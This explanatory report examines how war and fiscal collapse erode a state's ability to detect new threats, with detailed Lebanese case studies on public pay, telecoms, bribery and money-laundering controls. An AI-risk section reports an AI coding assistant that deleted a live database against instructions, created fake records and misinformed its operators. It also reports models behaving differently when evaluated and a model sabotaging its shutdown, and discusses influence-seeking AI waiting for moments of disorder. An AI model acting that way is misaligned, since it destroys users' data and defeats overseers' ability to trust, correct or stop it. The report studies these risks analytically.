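# How war and state collapse weaken a country's ability to detect and stop new threats

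## How a state notices and stops an unfamiliar threat

Governments detect epidemics, financial crime, espionage and computer break-ins through specialised offices that depend on staff, records and legal powers. War, sanctions and fiscal collapse damage those offices. Lebanon's currency lost most of its value after 2019, Afghanistan's foreign-funded government collapsed in August 2021, and fighting reached the ministries in Khartoum, Sudan's capital, in April 2023. In each country, many of the staff who watched for threats lost their pay, fled, or could no longer reach their files. Such a country may still cope with dangers it has met before, but it is less clear whether it can catch a new one. Researchers have recently begun to ask the same question about artificial intelligence.

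Political scientists call a government's ability to carry out its decisions state capacity. It depends on staff, money, information and authority, and a state can lose one of these while keeping the others. A ministry may keep its building and legal mandate after its engineers have left to drive taxis. Sanctions may cut off the software updates that engineers need without affecting their salaries.

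### The detection chain

A state responds to a danger through a detection chain of five steps: observe, recognise, report, authorise and act. In an outbreak of a new fever, for example, a nurse in a rural clinic sees three patients from one village, all with a high temperature and bleeding gums (observe). She has treated malaria for years and can tell that this is something else (recognise). She rings the district health office (report). An official with the necessary power and budget orders an investigation and tells the clinic to isolate the patients (authorise). A team drives out with gloves and sample tubes, takes blood and looks for everyone the patients have met (act).

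To stop an unfamiliar threat, a state has to recognise it, report it, authorise a response and act, though not always in that order. Recognition often comes after the report, when a laboratory examines the samples, and somebody may have to authorise the test first. But if any step is missing, the response usually fails. If a nurse recognises the fever but has no working telephone, nobody else can act on what the nurse knows. Each step also depends on a different part of state capacity. Recognition needs experienced staff, reporting needs a working line and someone to answer it, authorisation needs an official whose signature other people accept, and action needs fuel.

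Most states divide the early steps among a handful of bodies.

- A computer emergency response team (CERT) receives reports of cyber incidents and coordinates the response. It also passes on threat intelligence, meaning shared technical information about attackers, their tools and the traces they leave.
- The telecom regulator licenses the companies that run telephone and internet networks. In many countries it can order them to block traffic or fix a fault.
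- The bank supervisor inspects banks' books and can restrict or close a bank that breaks the rules.
- The financial intelligence unit receives and analyses banks' reports of suspicious transactions, and sends the serious ones to police or prosecutors.
- The intelligence service collects secret information, from human sources and intercepted communications, about plans that nobody is going to report voluntarily.
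- The civil registry records births, deaths and identities. Few people think of it as a watcher, but without it a bank cannot confirm that a customer exists, and a sudden rise in deaths is hard to see.
- Disease surveillance gathers case counts from clinics and laboratories, compares them with the number usual for the season, and sends people to investigate when the two diverge.

Several of these bodies can observe and report but have little power to act. A financial intelligence unit that finds a strange payment generally needs a court, a prosecutor or the police to take lasting action, so reports regularly pass from one institution to another and can get lost at each handover.

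### Why a new threat is harder to catch

In this report, a novel threat is a danger for which the responsible bodies have no existing signature, procedure or specialist. A signature is a known pattern that a person or a machine can match, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, a name on a sanctions list or a positive result on a measles test. A junior clerk or software alone can do the matching, so a weakened office may keep catching known threats for some time after its best people have left, if someone keeps the lists current.

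A new threat doesn't match anything on existing lists, so someone has to know what is normal, notice the departure from it, and persuade a superior who has never seen the threat either. Each of these steps can easily fail. The staff who know the normal pattern best are often the ones with job offers abroad. War also disrupts the pattern itself. Displaced families bring unfamiliar illnesses to clinics, traders switch from bank transfers to cash, and networks fail daily for mundane reasons, so an oddity that would have stood out in peacetime is one among many others. Standard tests can even do harm, because a tired official may take it as good news when fever patients test negative for every disease on the laboratory's list.

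War and state collapse also make it harder to authorise a response. Written procedures specify who is responsible for a known threat and what measures they may take. When a threat is new, someone has to take responsibility for it and risk blame for a false alarm, and an official who has not been paid in four months has little reason to volunteer.

### An invented example in numbers

If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the state stops 59% of the threats it faces (0.9⁵). If each step succeeds only half the time, the state stops about 3%, or one-nineteenth of the earlier share, even though every office still works on half of its cases. Repairing a single office barely helps. If a donor brings one step back to 90% and the other four stay at 50%, the figure rises to about 6%.

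An outside watcher changes the result far more. Suppose a foreign company or an international agency, on its own and independently of the state, would notice and stop 40% of the same threats. The state misses 97% of threats and the outsider would miss 60%, so both would miss 58%. At least one would stop the remaining 42%, with the outsider accounting for nearly all of the improvement.

That assumes the outsider can act alone, and many cannot. A foreign laboratory can identify a virus but cannot quarantine a village. Suppose the outsider's warning replaces only the first three steps, and local officials must still authorise a response and carry it out, with a 50% chance of success at each step. A warning reaches officials 47.5% of the time, from local sources or from abroad, and they act on a quarter of these warnings, so the chance of stopping the threat falls from 42% to about 12%.

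The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the steps fail independently. When wages go unpaid, staff stop coming to the clinic, the laboratory, the telephone exchange and the ministry in the same month. If wages arrive in half the months, and every step works 90% of the time in those months and 10% of the time in the others, each step still averages 50%. The chain now catches about 30% of threats over the year instead of 3%, because it works so well in the paid months, but in an unpaid month it catches one threat in a hundred thousand. The yearly average describes neither kind of month. It may be good enough for a threat that arrives at random, but it is badly misleading for threats that come with the bad months, as epidemics come with war, or for an adversary able to wait for a bad month.

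A cause of failure shared by a state and an outside watcher only does harm. The outside agency may depend on the state's own case reports, its staff may leave on the first evacuation flight, or one cut cable may disconnect both. In each case the outsider's 40% falls at the same time as the state's 3%. Dung and Mai (2025) raise the same problem for AI safety techniques. Developers combine several protections so that one can fail without disaster, but how well this works depends on how much the failures coincide.

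### Misaligned AI, rogue AI and loss of control

AI systems are a possible new threat. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A rogue AI is a misaligned AI acting outside the control of the people responsible for it. Loss of control means that those people can no longer constrain the system or reverse what it does.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, gives an everyday example of misalignment in which a chatbot trained to earn high satisfaction scores learns to agree with its users, even when they hold dangerous misconceptions. Nobody has lost control of the chatbot, because its owner can switch it off as soon as somebody notices the problem. Control can also be lost without a misaligned goal. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues,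 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats malfunction as a separate cause that would remain even if developers solved alignment. The difference matters when the affected state is trying to notice the threat, because a malfunctioning program doesn't try to hide, whereas a misaligned one may.

Stix and colleagues compared definitions of loss of control over AI in laws, expert statements and research papers and found no consensus on its threshold. Some definitions apply only to machines more intelligent than people. Some require that there be no clear way to regain control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. A deviation does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage, and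 people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A strict loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction.

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is based on American thresholds for a national-level event. This is a limitation here because countries differ in how easily they can contain the same event. A fully staffed bank supervisor might shut down an automated fraud within days, but the same fraud could run for months in a country whose supervisor has no inspectors. A loss too small to meet the American threshold could also matter a good deal there.

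Since nobody has a tested signature for a rogue AI, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues try to write some in advance. They borrow from Cold War military analysts, who listed the preparations an enemy would have to make before an attack and then watched for them. An indicator is a behaviour to look out for, and an indication is a documented instance of it. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. Some would leave traces an ordinary CERT could find, such as unexpected network connections or odd requests for permissions. Others appear only when someone compares a system's behaviour across users, or between testing and real use.

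Recent incidents suggest how an AI system could defeat particular steps in noticing and stopping a threat. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions, created more than 4,000 fake user records that could pass validation checks, and wrongly told its operators that they could not restore the data. Whatever the cause, this undermined observation. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models showed signs of knowing when they were being evaluated, and covert behaviour fell when they did. This could hinder recognition, because a clean test result may be a poor guide to later conduct. When Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tried to shut models down in the middle of a task, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early trials. Clearer instructions reduced such sabotage but did not end it in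 every model. All of this happened in companies and laboratories where people were on hand to notice.

### Why weak states might matter

The best-known argument linking AI catastrophe to moments of disorder comes from *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He argues that training keeps whatever scores well, and that a system that seeks influence for its own sake will score well because good scores get it deployed and trusted. Training may therefore produce such systems without anyone intending it. While society can still correct them, they gain most by being useful and looking harmless. But as institutions hand over more of their work, they reach a point where people could not recover if many automated systems failed together, and the influence-seeking systems then no longer have a reason to behave well.

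Christiano expects the break to come in "some period of heightened vulnerability", such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He argues that such a shock would be the first moment at which recovery is impossible, and that it would also push automated systems into conditions unlike those of their training, so that a few local failures spread into many. He adds that suppressing influence-seeking systems requires some advantage in knowledge over them. A state that has lost its specialists would presumably lose that advantage sooner. Such systems would do best by waiting for a bad month, which the averages in the numerical example conceal.

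The argument applies only in part to weak states. Christiano describes shocks to a society that relies on automation for its companies, police and army, and he doesn't discuss countries whose institutions have already collapsed. A ministry that works on paper has few automated systems that could fail together, so in that respect it may be safer than a rich one. In the discussion under the post, Christiano lists war among "exacerbating factors" and says he prefers to describe failure under business as usual, so that readers don't mistake the aggravating conditions for the cause. He is also wary of making unity and stability look like a solution when they are a stopgap. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, replied that because humanity is not unified in practice, a rogue AI could act earlier than it otherwise would. That is closer to a claim about fragile states, but it is a single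 clause in a comment. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that deceptive AI behaviour "may go undetected for extended periods of time" in places with conflict, political instability or weak oversight, because nobody there is likely to evaluate the systems continuously, test them adversarially or have independent experts check them. They expect the damage to be hard to notice, in the form of distorted policy advice, public messages or allocation of resources. In their example, an AI system that distributes humanitarian aid learns to favour speed of delivery, which is easy to measure, over reaching the people who are hardest to reach. The delivery figures look excellent, and the people who could contradict them are those who receive no deliveries.

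The mechanism is plausible and fits the detection chain well, but the evidence for it is thin. The aid system is hypothetical. For the wider point that failures of AI oversight are most dangerous where enforcement and auditing are weak, the paper cites an overview of the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The paper draws on four closed-door discussions among AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts in 2025, along with follow-up interviews and two crisis simulations. These methods can produce a considered judgement about fragile states, but they don't measure them. By the paper's own account, hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. No public record shows a misaligned AI exploiting a collapsed state, and the AI agents that broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026 did so from the test environments of large developers.

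The reasoning also has a gap, because the model behind a deceptive system will often run on a foreign company's servers, and that company may see what the host state (the state where a threat operates or has its victims) cannot. Testing the claim would mean comparing how long similar AI failures went undetected in countries with and without working oversight, and separating the failures that local officials caught from those that a provider caught. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer no such comparison.

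## Lebanon: public offices after salaries lost their value

The Lebanese state survived the financial crisis that began in 2019, and no rival government took over its ministries. Public offices kept their buildings, legal powers and organisation charts, but their employees' salaries lost almost all their value. Lebanon is therefore an imperfect test of what happens when a state loses its money before the other parts of its capacity. Favouritism had weakened the civil service long before the crisis, and war with Israel in 2024 and again in 2026 caused further damage.

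### One salary, from 2019 to 2026

For more than two decades the Lebanese pound traded at about 1,500 to the dollar, and the state paid its employees in pounds. The crisis began in August 2019. By March 2023 the pound had fallen to a record low of 100,000 to the dollar and inflation had passed 180%, the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National (2023) reported. The rate later settled near 89,000. The government left its 2017 pay scale unchanged, so salaries did not rise to make up for the pound's fall.

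A base salary of LL1 million a month was worth $667 in 2019. In 2024 the same salary was worth $11, at the average rate of LL89,687 to the dollar given in Lebanon Businessnews' *Public sector payroll two thirds below 2019*.

The government responded with top-ups. *Paying the Price* (Zoughaib, Atallah and Zoghaib 2025), a study for the Beirut think tank The Policy Initiative, lists 14 decrees between January 2021 and September 2024 that raised transport allowances or added "temporary" assistance. By May 2024 the base salary made up 7% of a public employee's pay, down from 94% in 2019. Pension contributions, overtime and performance bonuses all depend on the base salary, so directors have very little to offer a good engineer they want to keep.

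The table shows how these rises changed the LL1 million salary, excluding transport and fuel allowances. The sevenfold figure comes from the World Bank's *Lebanon* (2024), a diagnostic of the country's economy and institutions. The last two multiples come from *The truth about the six-salary rise*, an article on the Lebanese news site Lebanon24.

| Stage | Monthly pay | Value in dollars | Share of 2019 value |
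|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | LL1 million | $667 | 100% |
| After the collapse, no top-ups | LL1 million | $11 | 2% |
| After the first general rises (7 times base) | LL7 million | $78 | 12% |
| Before the 2026 rise (13 times base) | LL13 million | $145 | 22% |
| With the 2026 rise (19 times base) | LL19 million | $212 | 32% |

The 2026 pay rise has been slow to arrive. On 16 February the cabinet granted six more base salaries a month from 1 March, again as a temporary payment, with a cap of LL50 million (about $560), according to L'Orient Today's *Government plans VAT and tax hikes to fund public sector pay raises* (2026). Ministers taxed petrol to pay for it, and the next day protesters blocked main roads in and around Beirut, Newsday (2026) reported. Parliament released LL56.5 trillion (about $630 million) only in July, and did not pass the rise in value-added tax meant to cover part of the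 cost. The finance minister, Yassine Jaber, said the petrol levy would not be enough. When the cabinet decided to pay the arrears in instalments, unions demanded the whole sum at once and called a strike from 10 August, Lebanon24 reported. Public administration employees confirmed another strike for 30 September and 1 October, according to Libnanews' *Wages, transport and civil service* (2026).

Estimates of how much pay has recovered differ. The head of a public employees' association told AFP that the rise would bring pay to about 28% of its pre-crisis value (Arab News, *Lebanon finance minister defends tax hike after outcry*). *Full hours for the public sector, for half a salary*, by Zeinab Bazzi and Fouad Bazzi in the newspaper Al-Akhbar, gives 47%, counting every monthly benefit. Allowances probably explain much of the gap. A 2023 decree set the transport allowance at LL450,000, about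 $5, for each day at work. Several ministries have used the rise to ask staff to return five days a week. Some employees still cannot afford to travel in on Fridays, according to a staff meeting reported by Al-Manar, Hezbollah's television channel.

Public salaries look unlikely to regain their full value soon. The IMF's *Lebanon* (2026), based on a mission on public pay, found limited room for large across-the-board rises after the government meets its other commitments, including more recruitment for the security forces.

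### How many people left

Public sector payroll, including pensions, fell 69%, from $6.2 billion in 2019 to $2 billion in 2024, according to finance ministry figures that Lebanon Businessnews converted to dollars. The bank Credit Libanais used a different exchange rate for 2019 and got $6.73 billion, a fall of 71%. Most of the drop reflects the exchange rate, so it is a poor guide to how many people left.

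According to the World Bank, two of the seven posts in the finance ministry department that forecasts the budget and the economy were still filled. Nine people remained in the budget department and six in cash management, and the value-added tax unit had kept half its staff. Across the civil service, most of those who stayed came to the office one day a week because their pay did not cover the fuel. In L'Orient Today's *Lebanon's civil servants are leaving in droves*, a civil servant at a district office of the interior ministry said that work which used to take three days was taking one or two weeks.

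The state could not easily replace the people it lost. A 2017 law had frozen most hiring two years before the crisis, and the freeze still applied when people began to leave. The Civil Service Board finished a survey of public bodies in 2022 and found that just under 20,000 of 28,100 established posts were vacant. In September 2025 the minister for administrative reform, Fadi Makki, still put the vacancy rate at more than 70% and the workforce at about 8,000.

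These figures are a weak measure of the collapse. Forty-three bodies did not answer the survey, among them the security forces, which employ more people than the rest of the central government. Some "vacant" posts have someone doing the job without the title, and others are for paper clerks who are not needed. The figure of 8,000 also does not clearly show a loss, because Zoughaib and colleagues describe a core of about 15,500 administrators, fewer than 8,000 of them full-time, as tiny even before the crisis. The World Bank cites a rough pre-crisis estimate of 25,000 for the civilian administration, but nobody can calculate the loss without a reliable baseline. A pay proposal reviewed by the Institut des Finances Basil Fuleihan (2025), the finance ministry's research and training institute, was still not based on a census of public employees.

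The most quoted figure on departures, that nearly six in ten state employees were "either leaving or planning to leave", is the least well supported. It comes from Lamia Moubayed, the institute's head, in Reuters' *Public sector paralysed amid Lebanon's economic implosion* (2022), which mentions no survey. The figure also combines departures with plans to leave. Moubayed was well placed to judge the mood in the ministries, and the figure is best read as her judgement of it in August 2022. Later that year, in the L'Orient Today article on vacancies, she warned that part of the alarm about empty posts was a "myth".

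Nawal Nasr, who heads the administration employees' union, told L'Orient Today that the state was losing "the people who are able to leave", especially the young. An employee in the directorate that keeps the civil registry said his office had received no new colleagues in five years, and that each retiring official handed over to someone a few years from retirement. Skills had been declining since before the crisis, which the Institut des Finances Basil Fuleihan's *Facts and Figures about Civil Service in Lebanon* (2023) attributes to political, family and sectarian pressure on recruitment. It reports that the share of women in the public sector with a university degree fell from 32% to 26% between 2004 and 2016. The offices that most needed experienced people to notice anything unusual were therefore already short of them when the crisis began.

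### Which offices recovered

Zoughaib and colleagues compared the personnel budgets of 133 departments in 2019 and 2024. In Lebanese pounds, spending on embassy and consulate staff grew 47-fold, on customs staff 15-fold and on army staff 11-fold. But a dollar cost about 60 times as many pounds in 2024 as in 2019, so a department's budget had to grow about 60-fold to keep its dollar value.

Dividing these multiples by 60 gives the share of its earlier dollar value that each body kept. The missions kept about 78%, largely because the state pays diplomats in hard currency. Customs, which brings in revenue, kept 25%, the army 18%, and Ogero, the state telecom operator, 10%. The bodies that check on other officials, such as the Court of Audit and the Central Inspection, grew fourfold in lira as a group and kept about 7%. Administrative and civil service departments grew twofold in lira and kept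 3%.

These shares measure each department's whole staff bill, so they mix pay with headcount. Civil Defence's bill grew 34-fold mainly because a law turned volunteers into salaried employees. The government also put about 40% of the 2024 personnel budget into a general reserve, up from 1% in 2019, and presumably paid many top-ups from it, so most staff received more than their department's budget line shows. The ranking of departments is probably more reliable than the percentages, although outsiders cannot check how the cabinet divided the reserve. If the ranking is roughly right, the government protected the offices that represent the state, defend it and collect its revenue, and let the offices that audit it decline.

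### The technical bodies

Ogero runs the fixed telephone network and supplies data to every internet provider in the country. In March 2023 its annual budget was worth about $4 million, barely enough to fuel its relay stations, according to Developing Telecoms' *Network blackout imminent in Lebanon as Ogero workers strike over pay*. Employees announced an open-ended strike. On 25 March eleven exchanges went down at once, and Ogero's director general, Imad Kreidieh, told the broadcaster LBCI that an employee had apparently ordered colleagues not to refuel the Ras Beirut exchange, which links Lebanon to the outside world. LBCI's *OGERO central shutdown* (2023) left open whether this was sabotage or negligence.

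A missing diesel delivery seems to have caused the eleven telephone exchanges to fail together, but an attack on the network would look roughly the same from outside. Engineers who regularly see such failures have less reason to suspect an intruder behind the next one. According to This is Beirut, Ogero's union said in 2024 that cables for repairs were unavailable, many machines were out of service and every generator was defective. Machines record nothing without power, so each outage may also leave a gap in the logs that an investigator would need.

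Kreidieh told the news agency AWP in 2024 that the sector's real problem was the loss of engineers to private companies "whether in Lebanon or abroad". In both cases Ogero loses someone who knows what its network looks like on a normal day. An engineer who moves to a Beirut internet provider can still notice strange traffic and may still call a former colleague, but one who emigrates takes that knowledge out of the country.

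Tax officials notice other oddities, such as a company with large sales and no staff, or invoices from a supplier that doesn't exist. In the summer of 2022 the strike stopped tax collection for two months. Walid Chaar, who holds a doctorate and heads a directorate in the tax administration, told Reuters that he had not been to work since June and that the IT systems he had helped to introduce had since crashed. Revenue later recovered. LBCI's *'Transparency is not optional:' PM Salam presses lawmakers on public sector pay* (2026) reports Prime Minister Nawaf Salam's statement that it rose from $3.89 billion in 2024 to $6 billion in 2025 through better collection and tighter control of borders and ports. This is the government's own account, but it suggests that a depleted office can resume a familiar task fairly quickly when ministers make it a priority, whereas finding a kind of fraud that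 nobody has described yet takes the specialists who left.

The state's computers became easier to attack. The World Bank warned in August 2024 that personal data held by the government was at acute risk of cyberattack and catastrophic loss because key staff had left and essential maintenance had lapsed. Most government data centres were rudimentary, and often the only backups were on paper.

A few months earlier, on 7 January 2024, hackers had taken over the departure screens at Beirut airport and filled them with messages accusing Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed movement and political party, of dragging the country into war. The messages carried the names of two groups, one of which denied any part. The public learned of the break-in because the hackers wanted it seen, and the incident does not show whether airport staff would have noticed a quieter intrusion, such as a theft of passenger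 records. It is also weak evidence about the effect of salaries, since nothing published ties the breach to staff leaving or working unpaid, and hackers have also defaced screens at airports with well-paid staff.

The police's cybercrime bureau, part of the Internal Security Forces, is partly responsible for investigating such a case. The Forces' personnel budget grew 13-fold, so it kept about 22% of its dollar value, more than most civilian offices kept. But that budget also covers ordinary policing and prisons, so it doesn't show whether the bureau's few specialists stayed.

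### Why a bribe does more damage than an empty desk

A $20 bribe is worth about a week's wages to a clerk who earns $78 a month. Reuters reported that in August 2022 the vehicle registry was short of paper and was giving car buyers handwritten notes instead of official documents. Starting late that year, police arrested dozens of employees of the vehicle and land registries in Mount Lebanon, the region around Beirut, on suspicion of taking bribes, and offices closed for months.

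Bribery is harder to detect than absence, because an absent clerk leaves a queue at the counter and gaps in the files, while a bribed clerk leaves a complete file. Suppose a buyer bribes a clerk to register a van in the name of a man who died in 2015. The record has a name, a stamp and a signature, so an auditor who checks it finds nothing missing. Police who later trace the van get the dead man's name. Every office that relies on the registry now has false information, and more inspections of the paperwork would not find it.

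A bribed clerk sees the fraud and may recognise it, but the detection chain fails because the clerk has taken money not to report it. The earlier arithmetic gave each step a fixed chance of success, but when officials take bribes, that chance depends on how much the other side will pay. Most bribes buy faster handling of ordinary, lawful requests. Even these are dangerous, because a clerk who takes money for harmless shortcuts every day has no particular reason to question a harmful one.

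Bribery in Lebanon predates the collapse. The finance ministry's institute traces chronic corruption to the power-sharing arrangement that ended the civil war, and no before-and-after measure shows how much the loss of wages added to it. Part of the state could still make arrests, even while many judges were on strike over their own pay. But people from outside the registries caught the clerks, after the practice had become common enough to be hard to miss. Stopping it also left the region without its registries for months, a serious loss in a state with no spare staff.

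### Salaries from abroad

Foreign governments made up part of the lost pay at selected public bodies. The United States and Qatar paid about $100 a month each to some 80,000 soldiers, or roughly $96 million a year, according to Zoughaib and colleagues. For a soldier with a base salary of LL1 million, that was nine times the salary's dollar value. Reuters found that commanders ignored rules against second jobs so that soldiers could feed their families, and the army held together. Zoughaib and colleagues criticize the arrangement but accept that outside aid prevented the complete collapse of key security, health and education institutions. The state also gave the army larger pay rises than it gave most offices, so the effect of the foreign money is hard to isolate.

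Some of this support was well designed, such as a 2022 top-up scheme that addressed absence by paying only teachers who turned up. Other ministries negotiated their own allowances and travel payments with donors. The World Bank found that these separate deals fragmented pay across the public sector and discouraged staff who saw colleagues elsewhere earning more for similar work. Zoughaib and colleagues also argue that donors who deal with one ministry at a time give its minister something to distribute, which strengthens the patronage that had weakened the civil service.

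The argument for the payments is that a coordinated reform of all salaries was never available, and an unpaid army would have been far more dangerous than an unfair pay structure. That seems right for the army. The argument is less persuasive for the long run, because donors support work they can already see is important, such as border patrols and schools. Municipal and lower-level administrative staff received little or nothing. Few foreign governments would think of topping up a civil registry clerk's pay, although banks, police and tax inspectors all depend on the registry.

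## Lebanon: banking supervision in a cash economy

Some of the Lebanese state's most useful observers worked for commercial banks, which employ people to check customers' identities and look for unusual payments. The law requires the banks to report their suspicions to the authorities. When the banks failed after 2019, the authorities lost much of that information, just as inflation was driving staff out of the ministries.

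### How money-laundering controls work

Criminals launder money by passing it through accounts, companies or purchases until it looks lawful. To open a bank account, a person has to prove their identity, and a company has to name its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls it. The bank then learns how the customer normally uses the account. Software compares names with sanctions lists and flags unusual payments, and an employee decides whether there is an innocent explanation.

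If a bank finds no legitimate explanation for a transaction, it sends a suspicious-transaction report to the financial intelligence unit without telling the customer. Analysts compare the report with others and with tax, company and foreign records. If the case looks serious, the authorities freeze the money while prosecutors prepare charges, and a court may later confiscate it.

Lebanon's financial intelligence unit is the Special Investigation Commission, created in 2001. It is housed at the central bank and legally independent of it, although the bank's governor chairs it. It can freeze accounts, and it checks how banks, money changers and transfer firms apply anti-money-laundering rules. A separate body, the Banking Control Commission, supervises banks. Police who want financial records for a laundering case must request them from the Special Investigation Commission through the country's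 top prosecutor.

### From accounts to banknotes

In autumn 2019 the banks began to restrict dollar withdrawals and foreign transfers without any law on capital controls. Customers could not freely use their deposits. The money supply was still worth $64 billion in January 2025, but most of it was locked in the banks, according to Blominvest Bank's *Lebanon's Cash Economy* (2025). People kept any new dollars they earned out of the banks.

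A shopkeeper who bought $50,000 of refrigerators from an importer in 2018 would probably have paid by cheque. Two banks would have known the names of both parties, and either could have asked why a small shop was suddenly spending so much. In 2022 he would more likely have paid in banknotes. No bank would have checked his identity or compared the sum with his usual purchases, so the Special Investigation Commission would have received no report to analyse. If a prosecutor had heard about the deal later, there would have been no account to freeze.

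The fall in cheque clearing gives an idea of how far Lebanon has shifted from banks to cash. Banks cleared more than $3 billion of dollar cheques a month in 2019, while a later central-bank scheme for clearing them handled about $9 million a month, or 0.3% as much, according to Blominvest Bank's *Can Lebanon Evade FATF Grey List Again* (2024). The comparison somewhat exaggerates the shift, because the economy had shrunk by more than half in dollar terms and people also sold cheques on their old deposits for cash.

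Some cash still passes through firms that keep records. Lebanese abroad sent home about $6.5 billion in 2021, and a transfer firm that pays out such money knows the sender and the recipient, but cannot track what the recipient does with the cash. *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2023), by MENAFATF, the regional body that evaluates laundering controls, found that most financial companies monitored transactions satisfactorily, but that money changers in the lower of two licence categories, and some in the higher one, did not. Business had shifted towards the companies with the weakest monitoring.

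### How large the cash economy is

The World Bank's *Lebanon Economic Monitor* (2023) gives the best-known estimate of the dollar cash economy: 45.7% of GDP in 2022, up from 26.2% in 2021. The Bank defined it as the total dollar cash in circulation and stressed that most of the transactions were legal. People used cash because they had lost confidence in insolvent banks, whereas in other countries economists usually look for tax evasion or crime behind heavy cash use.

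Lebanon had no recent national accounts to work from, so the Bank's economists added up the ways in which dollars could have reached people's hands:

cash economy = change in pound notes, converted to dollars + deposits turned into cash + net remittances + central-bank reserves released + cash aid + spending by foreign tourists − capital flight

Each term needed assumptions. For example, the central bank let depositors withdraw $400 a month in banknotes under a scheme that 120,000 accounts had joined within three months. The economists multiplied these numbers over six months to get $288 million for 2021, then assumed the same number of accounts throughout 2022 to get $576 million. They also assumed that most of the remaining fall in dollar deposits, after deducting repaid loans, came from people selling cheques for cash at a discount, and that people spent all their remittances in cash.

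According to Credit Libanais's summary, the estimated size of the cash economy was $6.05 billion in 2021 and $9.86 billion in 2022. Its share of GDP rose mostly because estimated capital flight slowed sharply, and partly because GDP fell. If GDP had stayed at its 2021 level, the share would still have reached 43%. The increase is therefore poor evidence that people switched to cash on a large scale during 2022.

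The estimate is also weaker evidence of laundering than people often assume. It measures how much cash there was, and one banknote can pay for many purchases in a year, so 45.7% is not the share of payments made in cash. The formula also omits notes hoarded at home and notes smuggled over unofficial border crossings, though the smuggled money would interest a financial investigator most. The economists listed both as sources but called any figures for them highly speculative.

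Independent economists put the share higher than the World Bank did, according to AGBI, a business news outlet. Libnanews' *Cash economy* (2026) cautions against treating the 2022 estimate as current, and argues that cash has become lasting infrastructure. Savers now want immediate access to their money, and a bank offering good interest would first have to convince them that they could withdraw it.

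### The evaluation and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its regional partner for the Middle East and North Africa, MENAFATF, sent assessors to Lebanon in July and August 2022. They judged whether the laws met the standards and whether the system worked.

Lebanon's laws were rated much better than their enforcement. The country was fully or largely compliant with 34 of the 40 recommendations and partly compliant with the other six, according to *Lebanon's mutual evaluation report on AML/CFT measures released by MENAFATF*, from the state news agency NNA. But investigators made little use of financial intelligence in laundering cases, and the cases they pursued did not match the country's main risks, such as customs smuggling, tax evasion and drug trafficking.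 Freezes and seizures had led to a final confiscation for money laundering only once.

MENAFATF also found that Lebanon's agencies pursued many forms of terrorist financing but did not investigate the possible threat from "a major local paramilitary organization". Yuriditsky, who works for a commercial intelligence company, takes this to mean Hezbollah. If he is right, lack of information is unlikely to explain the failure, because the agencies knew Hezbollah existed. The failure probably came when somebody had to authorise an investigation of so powerful a movement.

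Banks were still filing most of the suspicious-transaction reports in 2022, and the assessors thought their checks on customers were satisfactory. This suggests that the cash economy did not leave the state entirely unable to detect suspicious money. The worst failures came later in the process, among police, prosecutors and courts. The evaluation does not compare these results with the years before the crisis, so it cannot show how much of this the collapse caused.

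The FATF put Lebanon on its grey list in October 2024, during the war between Israel and Hezbollah. A listed country agrees to a plan for correcting its weaknesses, and the FATF monitors its progress. Foreign banks may examine the country's payments more closely, but the FATF doesn't ask them to apply extra checks to every customer and warns them against cutting off whole classes of customers. The warning matters in Lebanon because a trader who loses access to transfers there is likely to turn to cash.

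### Laws and investigations since 2025

In April 2025 parliament loosened the banking secrecy law, which had long kept depositors' names from the Banking Control Commission's inspectors, and gave the commission and the central bank access to account records going back ten years. A second law, passed in July 2025, set out how the authorities should assess failing banks and restructure or close them, but it would apply only once a further law determined who would bear the losses. Neither law gives savers much reason to deposit new money.

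Lebanon has not yet satisfied the FATF. The FATF's statement of 19 June 2026, in *grey list* (FATF, 2026), listed ten areas for further work, including up-to-date ownership records, more prosecutions and court rulings, and the detection of currency, precious metals and stones crossing the border illegally. The FATF reviewed Lebanon again at its meeting of 28–30 October, and all ten remained open, according to *Out of the grey* (Rahme, 2026), a report for the broadcaster LBCI. The FATF acknowledged new instructions on financial sanctions and training for companies. Côte d'Ivoire, which had made a commitment to the FATF in the same month as Lebanon did, left the list at that meeting.

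Supervision has been slow to spread beyond the banks, for example to lawyers. MENAFATF found that professional secrecy prevented the Bar Association from checking whether its members followed the rules. According to *Wartime Strain Tests Lebanon's Anti-Money Laundering Reforms Ahead of FATF Review*, published by the Lebanese political party Kataeb, the Beirut association sent a compliance questionnaire in November 2025 to firms working in finance, commerce and property, and has since formed teams to visit their offices.

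The authorities have been more active on old cases. Libnanews' *Transfers abroad* reported that in September 2026 the central bank gave the financial prosecutor data on 45 to 50 directors and managers of seven banks. The data was for an inquiry into who moved money abroad between July 2019 and December 2023, while ordinary depositors could not. None of the directors and managers faced charges, and a transfer abroad was not in itself a crime. Naharnet's *Central bank says new audit to scrutinize transactions for graft* (2026) reported that on 17 August an outside firm had begun a forensic audit of central-bank transactions from roughly the same period.

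These inquiries are possible because bank records survive. Investigators can examine a suspicious transfer seven years later, when the political situation has changed and somebody is willing to authorise an investigation. A cash payment gives no early warning, and if nobody notices it at the time, it usually leaves nothing to examine later.

### What foreign banks could still see

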